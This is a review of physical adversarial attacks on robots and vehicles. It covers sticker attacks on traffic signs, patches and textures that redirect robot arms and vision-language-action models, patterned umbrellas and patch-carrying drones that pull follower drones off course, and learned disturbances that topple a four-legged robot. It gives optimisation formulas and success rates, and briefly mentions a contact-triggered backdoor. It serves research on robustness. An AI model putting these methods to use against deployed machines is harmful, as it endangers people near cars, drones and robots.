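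These results lend only limited support to simulated tests of adversarial attacks. Fremont and colleagues traced four of the six unsafe runs to poor planning and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. They traced only the sixth, the collision, to a failure to detect the pedestrian. A patch usually works by causing detection failures through details of colour and light that this experiment hardly tested. The study suggests that LGSVL can reproduce the traffic in a dangerous encounter, which matters once a patch has misled the car.

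### Published sign attacks on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered traffic signs consistently fooled one commercial system on a production car in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how widely such results apply. They reproduced three published attacks, which use stickers to hide a sign from a detector, on four recent car models. They optimised each attack on two publicly available detectors and applied it to stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Only one of the cars could read both types of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign and attack to test.

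The team drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it. The cars displayed every unaltered sign. The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign function, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. In the original papers, the average success rate was 51.6% when the attacks were moved between research detectors. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed production car in its original paper but fooled none of these four.

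Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason it is hard to hide signs from them. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as being there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, because the car remembers the sign after a single detection.

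The team recalculated the attacks' success on this basis, using printed signs and six research detectors that the attacks were not optimised against. The attacks hid the sign 39% of the time when averaged over distance, but only 12.6% of the time when they had to work throughout the approach.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Perhaps the stickers didn't work on most of the carmakers' detectors, which may be very different from the public ones.

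The low speed may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A car that first sees a sign from 50 m away takes about 22 seconds to reach it at 5 mph, but only about 4 seconds at 30 mph. If an attack had a 95% chance of hiding the sign in each second, independently of the others, it would hide the sign for the whole approach about 32% of the time at 5 mph and 81% at 30 mph. The real chances are unlikely to be independent, but a slower approach gives the car more opportunities to detect the sign.

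Memory makes it easier to trick a car into seeing a false sign, since one mistaken detection may be enough. In the recalculated results for one pair of attacks, the attack that created false signs succeeded 64% of the time, and the one that hid real signs succeeded 12% of the time. The team didn't test false signs on the four cars.

None of the three hiding attacks came from a driving simulator, so the sim-to-real gap can't explain their failures. The failures are evidence that an unknown production system is hard to attack, even with patterns made for the physical world. An attacker who starts in a simulator and lacks access to the target system would face that difficulty as well as the losses from rendering.

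### From a 1:16 car to a road vehicle

Most of the closed-loop evidence from physical cars comes from small ones, and not all of it necessarily carries over to road vehicles. The geometry of the image stays exactly the same if all sizes and distances grow in proportion. The table compares a scene for a 1:16 car with the same scene enlarged 16 times. It uses the camera from the earlier pixel calculation and an assumed braking deceleration of 6 m/s² for both cars.

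| | 1:16 car | Full-size car |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the patch | 18 cm | 2.9 m |
| Distance to the patch | 1 m | 16 m |
| Width in the image | 35 pixels | 35 pixels |
| Speed | 1.4 m/s | 22.4 m/s (50 mph) |
| Time to reach the patch | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
| Stopping distance | 0.16 m | 42 m |

The patch looks the same to both cameras and grows in the image at the same rate. But a patch that seems small in a laboratory can represent one the size of a billboard. A standard American stop sign is about 76 cm wide, so in a 1:16 scale test, a patch meant to fit on one should be less than 5 cm wide.

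Stopping distance does not scale this way, because it depends on the square of the speed. The small car can stop well before it reaches the patch, while the full-size car needs more than twice the available distance. A brief failure to detect an obstacle could therefore be harmless in the laboratory and cause a crash at 50 mph. In town, at 25 mph, the full-size car takes 1.4 seconds to cover the 16 m and needs about 10 m to stop, so the attack has to last longer and the car has more time to recover.

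Steering errors don't scale simply either. In the earlier drift calculation, a steering error of 5° accelerated the small car sideways at about 1 m/s². The same error at 50 mph would require 16 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide, so the car would slide. OpenPilot's limit on how fast the steering can turn would also delay such an error. But a full-size car has less room to drift for its size. The Donkey Car had to move 26 cm sideways to leave its track, equivalent to about 4 m at full size. By Sato and colleagues' calculation, a Toyota RAV4 in the middle of a highway lane touches the lane line after drifting 0.735 m.

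The small cars also lack many of the systems that could catch an error. In the attack trials described in the previous section, they mostly steered from a single camera. Fremont and colleagues' Lincoln had three cameras, precise satellite positioning and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A printed pattern barely changes an object's shape, so a lidar should still detect a pedestrian the camera misses. It helps less with reading signs. Sato and colleagues note that lidar or a detailed map could also reveal false lane lines, but that driver-assistance systems sold to the public generally used neither.

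The small cars also have no tracker, which would keep a separate record of the objects around them. Their steering networks mostly respond to the latest image. *SoK* cites an estimate that even an attack that fools an object detector 98% of the time may not be enough to disrupt a tracker. In this respect, a successful attack on a small car is better evidence about a driver-assistance system that steers from one camera than about a robotaxi with lidar, maps and a tracker.

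## Reading the trials on robot arms

Sato and colleagues had to test their road patch attack in separate parts, partly because they had no private track. With a robot arm, researchers can test the whole attack in one laboratory experiment. They can print the patch or object, put it in front of the robot's camera, let the robot act on what the camera records, and repeat the task dozens of times.

*Physical adversarial attack on a robotic arm* (Jia, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) tested an industrial card-gripping arm that used an object detector to find the card. With an adversarial patch in view, the detector gave a wrong location and the arm gripped the operator's hand instead of the card. Most later trials attack policies that turn images directly into movements and take in new images as the arm moves, so the attack has to keep working from one image to the next, as it does with cars.

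### Textured objects in front of a Fetch robot

The March 2026 paper by Lee and colleagues is the most useful arm study on transfer because it gives both simulated and physical rates for the same kinds of object. In simulation, the attack targets the soup-can policy described earlier, which was trained by reinforcement learning. Its camera sits on the gripper's wrist, so the view changes with every movement.

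The researchers optimised the textures with the hybrid rendering described earlier, running the policy for ten steps at a time so that the gradient came from views the gripper reached. They started with distant views and moved on to close ones, so large blotches formed before fine detail. In simulation, the gripper went to the adversarial object in 80% of runs with this order, compared with 74% when they mixed all distances from the start.

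The choice of loss mattered far more. When the team optimised a texture only to make the policy's actions as wrong as possible, 15% of runs failed, compared with 82% for the texture that attracts the gripper. A wrong movement tends to turn the wrist camera away from the object, after which the policy recovers, whereas a texture that attracts the gripper stays in view.

For the physical test, the team also varied the simulated lighting at random during optimisation. They then made a cube and a cylinder and placed them in front of a Fetch robot in two scenes. The robot had to reach a soup can in scene A and a cube-shaped object in scene B. Each pairing of scene and object had 30 runs, one for each combination of five starting gripper positions and six object arrangements. The table gives percentages of runs.

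| Scene and adversarial object | Targeted, simulation | Targeted, Fetch | Any failure, simulation | Any failure, Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cube | 71.6 | 60.0 | 80.6 | 73.3 |
| A, cylinder | 76.2 | 73.3 | 84.6 | 76.7 |
| B, cube | 72.8 | 50.0 | 83.0 | 60.0 |
| B, cylinder | 75.4 | 53.3 | 85.4 | 63.3 |

The targeted rate fell in every pairing, by 3 to 23 points. Across all 120 physical runs, the gripper went to the adversarial object in 71, the correct object in 38 and neither in 11. This is good evidence of artefact transfer.

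### Why the Fetch figures are lower

Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to lighting, shadows and printing quality. They may be right, but they don't say whether the Fetch ran the same policy weights as the simulated robot. The simulated gripper was modelled on a different make of robot, so they may have had to adapt or retrain the policy for the Fetch. A change of policy alone could explain a loss of this size. In simulation, one texture's targeted rate fell by 8 to 22 points against policies built on other vision networks.

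Starting distance could also explain part of the loss. In simulation, the targeted rate was 62% when the gripper started 25 to 36 cm from the adversarial object and 97% when it started 69 to 80 cm away. The paper doesn't give the starting distances for the Fetch runs. If most of them started close to the object, the physical rate would be lower even if the printed texture worked perfectly.

Because runs without an adversarial object are missing, the overall failure rate on the Fetch may count the robot's ordinary misses as successes for the attack. This error affects the targeted rate less, since a robot that simply performs badly will seldom stop within 10 cm of one particular wrong object. The share of runs that ended near neither object was about the same on the Fetch (9%) as in simulation, and a policy that worked poorly on the physical robot would probably have produced more such runs.

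A plain cube and cylinder would still have been a valuable control. The policy may tend to approach any conspicuous object, in which case the targeted rate would include approaches that the texture did not cause.

The larger loss in scene B is harder to explain. The simulated targeted rates were about 74% in both scenes, but the Fetch went to the adversarial object in 40 of 60 runs in scene A and 31 of 60 in scene B. Lee and colleagues offer no reason. The scenes differ in their surroundings and in the object the robot had to reach, and the second target may also have required a different policy. The robot probably wasn't confusing two cubes, since the adversarial cube did slightly worse in scene B than the cylinder did. With so few runs, the difference could also be due to chance.

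The team's further tests on the robot make chance a more plausible explanation. The table gives targeted rates in per cent, with a range where they tried several light levels.

| Condition | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test (cube, cylinder) | 60.0, 73.3 | 50.0, 53.3 |
| Dim light, three levels | 50.3–53.3 | 46.7–50.0 |
| Bright light, two levels | 53.3–56.7 | 50.0–53.3 |
| Light changing during the run | 36.7 | 33.3 |
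| Object moved during the run | 46.7 | 40.0 |
| Object 40–70% hidden | 43.3 | 36.7 |

Under the five steady lights, the average was 53% in scene A and 50% in scene B, so most of the difference between the scenes disappeared. The cylinder's 73% in scene A looks like the exception. The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't identify the object used in the lighting tests. One of the figures, 50.33%, can't come from 30 runs and is probably a misprint.

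Changing light weakened the attack more than steady dim or bright light did. The team used a monitor to vary the light on the scene while the arm moved. The robot then reached its correct target in half the runs, compared with 30% in scene A and 37% in scene B under steady lights. The changing light seems to have disrupted the texture more than it disrupted the policy. Optimising the texture over random lighting may not have prepared it for light that changes within one run.

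The results for partly hidden objects are more worrying because they show that the attack doesn't depend on a clear view of the whole texture. With roughly half of the pattern hidden, the gripper still went to the object in about 40% of runs.

### A printed patch in front of a ROKAE arm

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, did report runs without an attack. (They are not the Wang, Han and colleagues who published the 2024 study of VLA models.) They ran OpenVLA on a ROKAE xMate arm with an overhead camera, and mounted an 18 cm printed patch on a rigid support facing the camera. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it.

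The arm put a bottle into a pot in 72% of runs without the patch and 12% with it. It moved a toy tiger from one bowl to another in 58% of runs without the patch and 8% with it. In both tasks, the patch caused failure in more than 80% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

Whether this is evidence of transfer from simulation depends on which images the team used to make the patch. Their attacker observes only the start of a run, 40 frames by default, along with the robot's actions and the position of its hand. The method first places the patch where the model's attention is highest in the last frame. It then optimises the pattern to shift the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the hand's path sharply.

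In the simulated tests, the frames come from LIBERO. For the ROKAE, they probably came from the arm's own camera, because the method needs the opening frames of the task under attack. Wang and colleagues don't confirm this, but if it is right, no simulator was used to make the printed patch. The trial would then be strong evidence that a printed patch can defeat OpenVLA on a physical arm, but not that a patch made in a simulator can.

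The simulated and physical results would still help show whether the attack has similar outcomes in both settings. When the attack used the first 30 frames of a run, it caused failure in 81% of LIBERO runs on average, and the failure rates on the arm were 88% and 92%. The arm also failed more often without the attack, at 28% and 42%, compared with about 24% for OpenVLA in LIBERO. The tests also differ in timing, because in simulation the patch appears partway through the run that supplied the frames. Nobody can print and mount a patch that quickly, so the physical attacker must have used images from before the run.

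The set-up suited the attacker because the camera didn't move and the patch faced it. The pattern therefore kept nearly the same size and shape in every frame, much as a pasted patch does. In the simulated tests, the patch was 42 pixels wide. With the camera from the earlier pixel calculation, an 18 cm square would appear that wide from about 83 cm away. Fine detail also seems to matter little to this attack, since blurring the patched images in simulation lowered its average success by less than a point. That may help explain why the patch still worked when printed.

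Many arms have more than one camera, which makes them harder to attack. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of VLA models that includes a test on a physical Aloha robot, found that an adversarial object reduced the robot's success rate by 14 to 19% when visible to one camera and by 31 to 40% when visible to three. The object also did more harm through a wrist camera than through the one above the table.

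The ROKAE trial had no control with an unoptimised patch. Two studies of OpenVLA in simulation suggest how much such a patch might lower success. Lu and colleagues found that a patch of random noise lowered the model's average success in LIBERO from 76.5% to 71.7%. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, an ordinary-looking picture lowered it to 60.5%. These drops of 5 and 16 points are far smaller than those of 60 and 50 points on the ROKAE, so the optimised pattern probably caused most of the decline there. But a board standing in a real workspace may disturb a policy more than a picture added to a simulated image.

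### Making the arm pick up the wrong object

When a patch makes the robot do a specific wrong thing, its effect is easier to distinguish from general confusion. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a test of this kind on an SO-101 arm. The instruction was to pick up a toy bee, and the attacker wanted the arm to pick up a watch instead.

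Without a patch, the policy picked up the bee in all 15 runs when told to, and the watch in 14 of 15. With a printed patch on the wall, it picked up the watch in 8 of 15 runs when told to pick up the bee. A policy this reliable would be unlikely to make that mistake so often by chance.

The researchers kept updating the patch's targets for the states the robot reached under attack, so the optimiser could respond to changes in the robot's path. They also allowed for perspective and calibrated the colours. A patch from another method, at the same place on the wall, redirected the arm in 4 of 15 runs. The difference between 8 and 4 could easily be chance, so the trial is better evidence that redirection works than that the new method improves on the other.

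### Demonstrations with few or no counts

Lu and colleagues tested their patch on a physical robot, running three tasks three times each, and all nine runs failed. They moved the patch between trials and report that its position made no difference. They don't name the robot or the victim policy, and they show successful runs without the patch but don't say how often the policy failed without it. Even if that rate was 40%, nine failures in a row would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 sets of nine runs, so the patch almost certainly had an effect. We can't tell from the trial whether the optimised pattern mattered, because they tried no other patch on the robot.

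The perfect score is also hard to reconcile with their simulated results. They describe the physical attack as black-box, but in their hardest simulated black-box test, against a VLA model called π0, the patch lowered the model's average success rate only from 92% to 86%, or to 83.5% when they made the patch from real footage.

The physical victim may have been more like the surrogate than π0 is. Patch size is another possible explanation. In simulation, another victim completed about 80% of its tasks when the patch covered 3% of the image and 21% when it covered 10%. The paper doesn't report how much of the physical camera's view the patch filled.

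*Hidden in Plain Sight* (August 2026) presents DURA, an attack that uses an image-generating model to make adversarial patches look like ordinary pictures. In the physical test, a Franka arm with one fixed camera had to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm completed the task without a patch. In another run, it stopped when the researchers put the printed patch in view, resumed when they took the patch away, and stopped again when they put it back.

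This sequence is a useful check, because a policy that was just bad at the task would not stop and start with the patch. But any new picture might have stopped the arm, since standing still is a fairly natural response to an unfamiliar image. The paper also reports that the arm wrongly moved forward, which is better evidence that the patch controlled it. The paper gives no number of physical runs for either effect and doesn't make clear whether the printed patch came from simulated or real images. The high "physical" success rates in its main table come from the simulator.

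*One Patch, Many Policies*, from November 2026, may be a case of artefact transfer, because Liu and colleagues made the two patches in simulation before printing them and testing them on a robot. But the main text gives no figures for that trial, so it doesn't show how much of the simulated effect remained.

One of their simulated experiments would make a good test on a physical arm. They chose tasks in which the robot handles two objects, and put the patch under the second. In 300 runs with each of two patches, the robot completed 3.3% and 2.3% of the tasks. In 87% and 90% of the failures, it had already handled the first object correctly. If a physical arm also failed mainly at the object above the patch, a poor policy and general confusion would both be unlikely explanations.

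### Blocking the arm's path with boxes

Some attacks on arms use the shape of the scene instead of its appearance. In *Occluding the Solution Space*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026) place small boxes to obstruct a motion planner, the software that searches for a collision-free path to a goal. The attacker needs to know the arm's dimensions and joints, the scene's layout, and the goal, but not which planner the robot uses.

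The method divides the space around the arm into 2 cm cells. It then samples 15,000 collision-free poses of the arm and gives each cell v a score:

H(v) = Σ w(q), summed over every pose q in which part of the arm occupies v

w(q) = m(q) · c(q)

Here m(q) is high if the hand can move freely in all directions from that pose, and c(q) is high if the arm is well clear of existing objects. A cell scores high if the arm occupies it in many poses where m(q) and c(q) are high. The method puts the first 5 cm box where it covers the highest total score, then each further box where it adds the most to that total. It keeps the boxes at least 10 cm from the starting pose and the goal, because a box right next to either would make the task trivially impossible.

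The team tested three planners in three simulated scenes with a Franka arm, running each of the nine combinations 500 times. Each planner had five seconds to find a path. The table gives the range of success rates across the nine combinations.

| Number of boxes | Boxes placed at random | Boxes placed by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75–98% | 62–83% |
| 3 | 75–99% | 22–65% |
| 5 | 73–99% | 0% |

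The random boxes serve as a control, which most of the patch trials lack. Five random boxes barely affected the planners, so the attack succeeded because of where it put its boxes. A rate of 0% shows only that the planners never found a path within five seconds, and one may still have existed.

Tang and colleagues ran the physical test on a Rokae xMatePro7 arm. A depth camera recorded the workspace, and software turned the recording into a three-dimensional model. The team used the model to calculate where the boxes should go, then fixed real boxes at those positions. With one box, the planner could still find a path, though a tighter one. With three or five, it consistently failed to find a path in time, and the arm stopped safely.

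They describe this as a close match to simulation but give no physical counts. With three boxes, the simulated planners had succeeded in 22 to 65% of runs, so the physical result seems to have been worse for the robot. Noise in the camera's model might have narrowed the gaps between objects, or the physical scene might have been harder. The test also measures agreement of outcomes rather than artefact transfer, because the team recalculated the positions for a different arm and scene.

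Even so, there are good reasons to expect this kind of attack to transfer. The planner uses each box's position and shape, so a change in colour or lighting makes little difference as long as the depth camera detects the box. Small measurement errors also matter less than they would for a faint printed pattern, because a 5 cm box that is a few millimetres out of place still blocks most of the same space.

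The planner's failure is also less dangerous than the failures in the patch trials, because the boxes really are in the way and stopping is a reasonable response. In simulation, by contrast, learned policies under attack often slowed near a box, drifted into it and got stuck. With three boxes placed by the attack, OpenVLA never completed its task, and π0.5, a newer VLA model, completed it in 14% of runs. With three random boxes, the rates were 44% and 58%. Tang and colleagues' physical test used only a planner, so it doesn't show whether a real arm controlled by a VLA model would also hit the boxes.

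Some attacks based on shape are still hard to simulate accurately. *AdvGrasp* (2025) deforms the object that the robot has to lift, so that gravity twists it more strongly in the gripper and a small disturbance can dislodge it. Printing and lighting shouldn't matter much to such an attack, but it does depend on weight, friction and the exact points of contact, which a simulator can get wrong even when it has the object's shape right.

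## Reading the trials on drones and walking robots

A drone has to stay in the air and a walking robot has to keep its balance, so an attack can make them fail in more ways than a robot arm, which can simply stop. This also puts expensive hardware at risk in physical tests. Few teams have tested adversarial attacks on either kind of machine outside a simulator. Most of the physical drone trials involve drones that follow a person, and the main trial on a walking robot doesn't use a patch or texture.

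### A patch carried by a second drone

The Crazyflie is a very small drone that can follow a person using a neural network called PULP-Frontnet. The network takes a greyscale image of 160 by 96 pixels and estimates the person's position relative to the drone. The controller moves the drone to keep that position in the centre of its view, so a false estimate pulls the drone off course.

Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, proposed mounting a patch on a second drone. The attacker can then choose where the patch appears in the victim's picture, and so which false position the network outputs. They optimise the patch P together with K placements, T₁ to T_K, one for each false position:

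P*, T* = argmin over P, T of (1/N) Σ_C Σ_k ‖ p_k − f( place(C, P, T_k) ) ‖

Here C is one of N recorded camera images, "place" pastes the patch into C, f is the network, and p_k is the false position the attacker wants. Each T_k sets the patch's size and its horizontal and vertical position. The attacker then uses these placements to determine where to fly.

Optimising everything at once can get stuck in a poor solution. The best method began by optimising everything at once, then refined the placements separately from several random starting points. Its average error was 42% lower, but it took about 30 times as long.

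The team used 4,028 images published with PULP-Frontnet and kept a tenth of them for testing. They tried to make the network report two false positions, each a metre ahead and a metre to one side. The average test error was between 0.02 and 0.10 (in metres, according to the formula), depending on the starting pattern. The best result came from starting with a picture of a face, which had misled the network somewhat even before optimisation.

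A second paper, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023), reports the flights. The team added 2,116 images from their own laboratory and randomly distorted the pasted patches to imitate the effect of air flow. They also allowed for quantisation, which rounds the network's weights to whole numbers so that the network fits on the drone. This rounding can make some patches less effective. With one optimisation method, patches made for the unrounded network had an error of 0.192 when tested on the rounded one, compared with 0.048 for patches made for the rounded network. With another method, the errors were 0.052 and 0.046.

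In the flights, the attacking drone carried two printed patches meant to move the victim along a curve that reached half a metre to either side. The table gives the victim's average distance from the attack's target position.

| Flying space contained | Average distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Victim and person | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| Victim and attacker | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| Victim, person and attacker | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

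Hanfeld and colleagues conclude that the attacker can force the victim onto its path, but the figures are weak support for this. A victim hovering in the middle of the path, at the right distance and height, would never be more than 0.5 m from its target. If the path were a regular side-to-side wave, the victim's average distance from the target would be about 0.32 m (0.5 × 2/π), slightly better than the best result in the table.

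That best result was also partly due to luck. In the second half of the flight, the person distracted the victim from the attacker, and the person's route happened to lower the error. Drag on the patch prevented the attacker from flying fast, which kept the errors high throughout. The paper doesn't say how many flights were made with each of the three set-ups, and there was no flight with a blank card or an ordinary picture of a face.

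This trial tests artefact transfer, because the team printed the patches and flew them in front of a moving victim. But it optimised the patches on real camera images, not in a simulator, so the flights provide no evidence about how much an attack weakens when it moves from a renderer to the physical world.

### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

Drones that follow a person often estimate distance from the size of the box their tracker draws around that person. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer until the box returns to its original size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploits this with a patterned umbrella that the person opens towards the drone. The tracker locks on to a small part of the pattern. If the resulting box is half as wide as it should be, the drone halves its distance.

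With an ordinary pattern, the drone stops once the false box reaches the right size. The team therefore also made "progressive" patterns, which make the tracker select a proportionally smaller region as the camera approaches. They optimised both kinds on drone video of two people in two places, using a renderer to add the umbrella.

The researchers first tested printed umbrellas on a drone they had built themselves, with trackers whose internals they knew. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand until the tracker's box regained its original size. From seven starting distances between 6 and 12 m, both progressive umbrellas always brought the drone within 0.5 m, and the four ordinary ones never did. The paper also reports 100% success rates for bringing the drone within 9 m, the range of a net gun, but these are less impressive because several of the starting distances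 were already within that range.

The team then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing how their trackers worked.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

These are the most convincing drone results because the machines were ordinary products in free flight. The DJI Mini's controller screen also showed the tracking box shrinking onto part of the umbrella, so the tracking error explains why the drone approached.

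It is less clear that the attack needed an optimised pattern. The only umbrella that worked on all three drones was an ordinary one whose pattern looks like a standing person. The results for commercial drones include no flights with a plain umbrella or a printed photograph. In the team's tests on recorded video, a photograph of the tracked person scored 46% against the tracker this umbrella was designed for, compared with 42% for the umbrella and 79% for the progressive pattern. A photograph might therefore have worked on the commercial drones too, at least for a person the attacker had photographed in the same place.

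### From a drone simulator to a flight

Nobody appears to have published a flight test of a patch or texture made in AirSim, Gazebo or another drone simulator to attack tracking, landing or obstacle avoidance. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision* (2025) tests patches against tracking in AirSim. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) also uses AirSim, but its attack falsifies the drone's position rather than its camera images. Other papers with "aerial" in the title, such as *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), are about detecting vehicles in images taken from above.

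The closest case may be an attack on visual odometry, which estimates a drone's movement from its camera images. Hanfeld and colleagues report that Nemcovsky and colleagues placed patches at fixed positions in simulated and real settings and caused large errors in the estimated distance travelled. These errors don't show that a drone would leave its course. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) finds that researchers have tested most defences only in simulation or controlled laboratories.

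Two attacks on motion sensors transferred from a simulator to physical drones. One of them, *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026), uses sound to disturb the gimbal, the motorised mount that steadies a drone's camera. The picture drifts, and the tracker switches to another person or loses its target. The team measured how the gimbals of two commercial drones respond to sound and put those measurements into Gazebo. The attack disrupted tracking in 93.6% of simulated trials and 95.5% of physical trials, which included both bench tests and flights. These results show that the outcomes agree, not that a particular sound transfers, because the attacker works out the sound during each attack. The rates probably match so closely because the simulator used measured gimbal responses instead of predicting them from theory.

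In *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, Han and Kim trained an attack policy that feeds false readings into a drone's gyroscope. The autopilot reacts to the gyroscope immediately, but can recognise a false rotation only after GPS shows the drone drifting. In simulation, a constant error of about 3.4° per second made a hovering drone drift about 400 m on average, while a comparable error in the accelerometer moved it 2.2 m.

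The trained policy steered 85.1% of simulated flights into a target region with a 10 m radius and also redirected a physical drone into a chosen region. Han and Kim describe their results as an upper bound because they assume the attacker can already inject false readings and observe the drone. One reason to expect transfer is that the simulator ran the real autopilot software, which contained the weakness.

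### Making a four-legged robot fall

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also trained a program to attack a machine through its motion. The target was ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose walking policy had performed well in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest held underground. The policy had learned to walk in simulation, with random noise and pushes to prepare it for the physical world.

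| What the attacker changed | Limit | Tested on the physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Walking command | 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways, 0.5 rad/s turning | Yes |
| Robot's estimate of its own orientation | 3° | Yes |
| Force on the feet | 15 N | No |

Each disturbance took at least 0.2 seconds to rise from zero to its limit. The 3° limit is realistic, since ANYmal's own estimate was sometimes off by almost that much on a flat indoor floor.

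The attacker is a network that receives the robot's sensor readings 50 times a second and outputs the next disturbance. It learned by trial and error in simulation, with this reward at each step:

r = −alive + a · g_z + b · (ω_x² + ω_y²) + c · Σ max(0, |τ_j| / τ_lim,j − 1)

The term "alive" is 1 until the robot fails, so the attacker gains by making it fail quickly. The other terms reward progress towards a fall. The value g_z rises from −1 to 1 as the robot tips over, ω_x and ω_y are its roll and pitch rates, and the sum counts joint torques τ_j beyond their limits. A further penalty on the network's weights keeps the disturbances smooth. Without it, they jumped between extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do.

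The attacker's goal mattered, as it did with Lee and colleagues' gripper. When Shi and colleagues rewarded the attacker only for lowering the walking policy's score, the robot walked badly but did not fall. The attacker also needed at least two kinds of disturbance to topple the robot within these limits, and any two were enough.

In a simulated control test with a simpler walking policy, four kinds of standard push, mostly random and limited to 100 N, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The learned attacker always succeeded under the same limit. One hundred volunteers with a robotics background each had five minutes to make the robot fall and could also change some of the walking commands, but only three succeeded. The learned attacks therefore exploit a more specific weakness than sensitivity to being pushed.

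For the physical test, the team used only false commands and orientation errors, because they couldn't reproduce the simulated forces accurately. With orientation errors of up to 2°, the robot stayed upright both in simulation and in the laboratory. With errors of up to 3°, it fell in simulation, and the physical robot was toppling when a safety stop triggered. This is artefact transfer, and the artefact is a learned program. As far as the paper describes, the walking policy was also the same in both settings, which avoids a confounder present in the Donkey Car study.

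The paper doesn't say how many physical runs were made, so each result could come from a single attempt, and we can't tell how often the attack works. But the change from safe to unsafe fell between the same two settings in simulation and in the physical trials, which is more informative than a single dramatic fall.

Shi and colleagues then retrained the walking policy in simulation, using the learned attacks 5% of the time. New attackers failed to topple the retrained robot, in simulation or in physical tests, at any orientation limit tried from 0.1° to 5°. It also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a mattress, where the original policy had quickly lost balance. This training would have been less likely to help if the original weakness had been only a fault of the simulator. The paper again gives no counts.

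Later accounts can make the physical result sound broader than it was. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, describes the attack as acting on commands, readings and forces at once, but it did so only in simulation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests new attacks on ANYmal in a physics simulator. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains a humanoid robot against learned attacks to make its policy more robust.

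### What each simulation has to get right

Optimising the flying patch requires an estimate of how bright, large and sharp it will look in the victim's small greyscale image. Colour matters less than for most patches because the network receives only brightness. Recorded images provided a realistic background but did not capture the attacker's flight, where drag turned out to be one of the main limits on the attack.

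The umbrella attack depends on how the tracker responds and how the drone estimates distance from the size of the tracking box. Exact flight dynamics matter less if the drone approaches slowly. The commercial software is a bigger unknown. Xie and colleagues suspect that the DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed because it checks its tracking in ways that the two lighter drones don't.

The attack on ANYmal needs no renderer because software adds the error to the numbers that the walking policy receives, in the same form in simulation and on the physical robot. The simulator does have to model masses, motors and foot contact accurately, especially when the robot is close to falling. It was already accurate enough for a policy trained in it to walk on the physical robot, which is a better starting point than most patch attacks have.

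Contact with uneven ground is harder to simulate. In simulation, the learned attacker sometimes turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase before toppling it, but the team kept the physical attacks to flat ground for safety. *StepTrigger* (2026) uses contact with a patch on the floor to trigger a hidden behaviour in a legged robot. Its tests ran entirely in the Gazebo simulator, where delays and sudden jumps in contact affected both the pressure readings and the robot's path.

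The learned attacker also bases each disturbance on the robot's latest readings, so unlike a printed patch, it can partly adjust when the physical robot moves differently from the simulated one. A drone carrying a patch can move it, but the printed pattern stays the same.

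## Comparing simulated and physical failure rates

Most of the trials described so far report one failure rate from a simulator and another from a physical machine, and the gap between them is hard to interpret. The attack may have weakened, but the scenes, the policy or the definition of failure may also have differed, or there may have been too few physical runs. A paired test avoids most of these problems by setting up each scene in both the simulator and the laboratory and comparing the two outcomes. None of the attack trials covered so far includes every step of a paired test.

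### The steps of a paired test

To measure transfer, researchers choose one patch or texture from simulated results alone, make it, and leave it unchanged once physical runs begin. If they instead print several and report the best, the physical runs become part of the search for an attack. Suppose five textures each make a robot fail half the time, and each gets ten runs. The best of the five will show a 68% failure rate on average, purely by luck. Attackers are free to tune a patch on the real robot, but the result no longer measures how well the attack found in simulation works.

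Next, researchers run the same policy in matched scenes, with the same weights, image processing and timing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that changing the control rate or the number of past images the policy receives alters the system under test. To match scenes, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, suggest overlaying a reference image on the camera's view and moving the objects until they line up. They compared two shirt-folding policies from five starting positions. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs overall, but both always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If a team ran its attack mostly from the hard position and its control runs mostly from the easy ones, even a patch with no effect would appear to cause failures.

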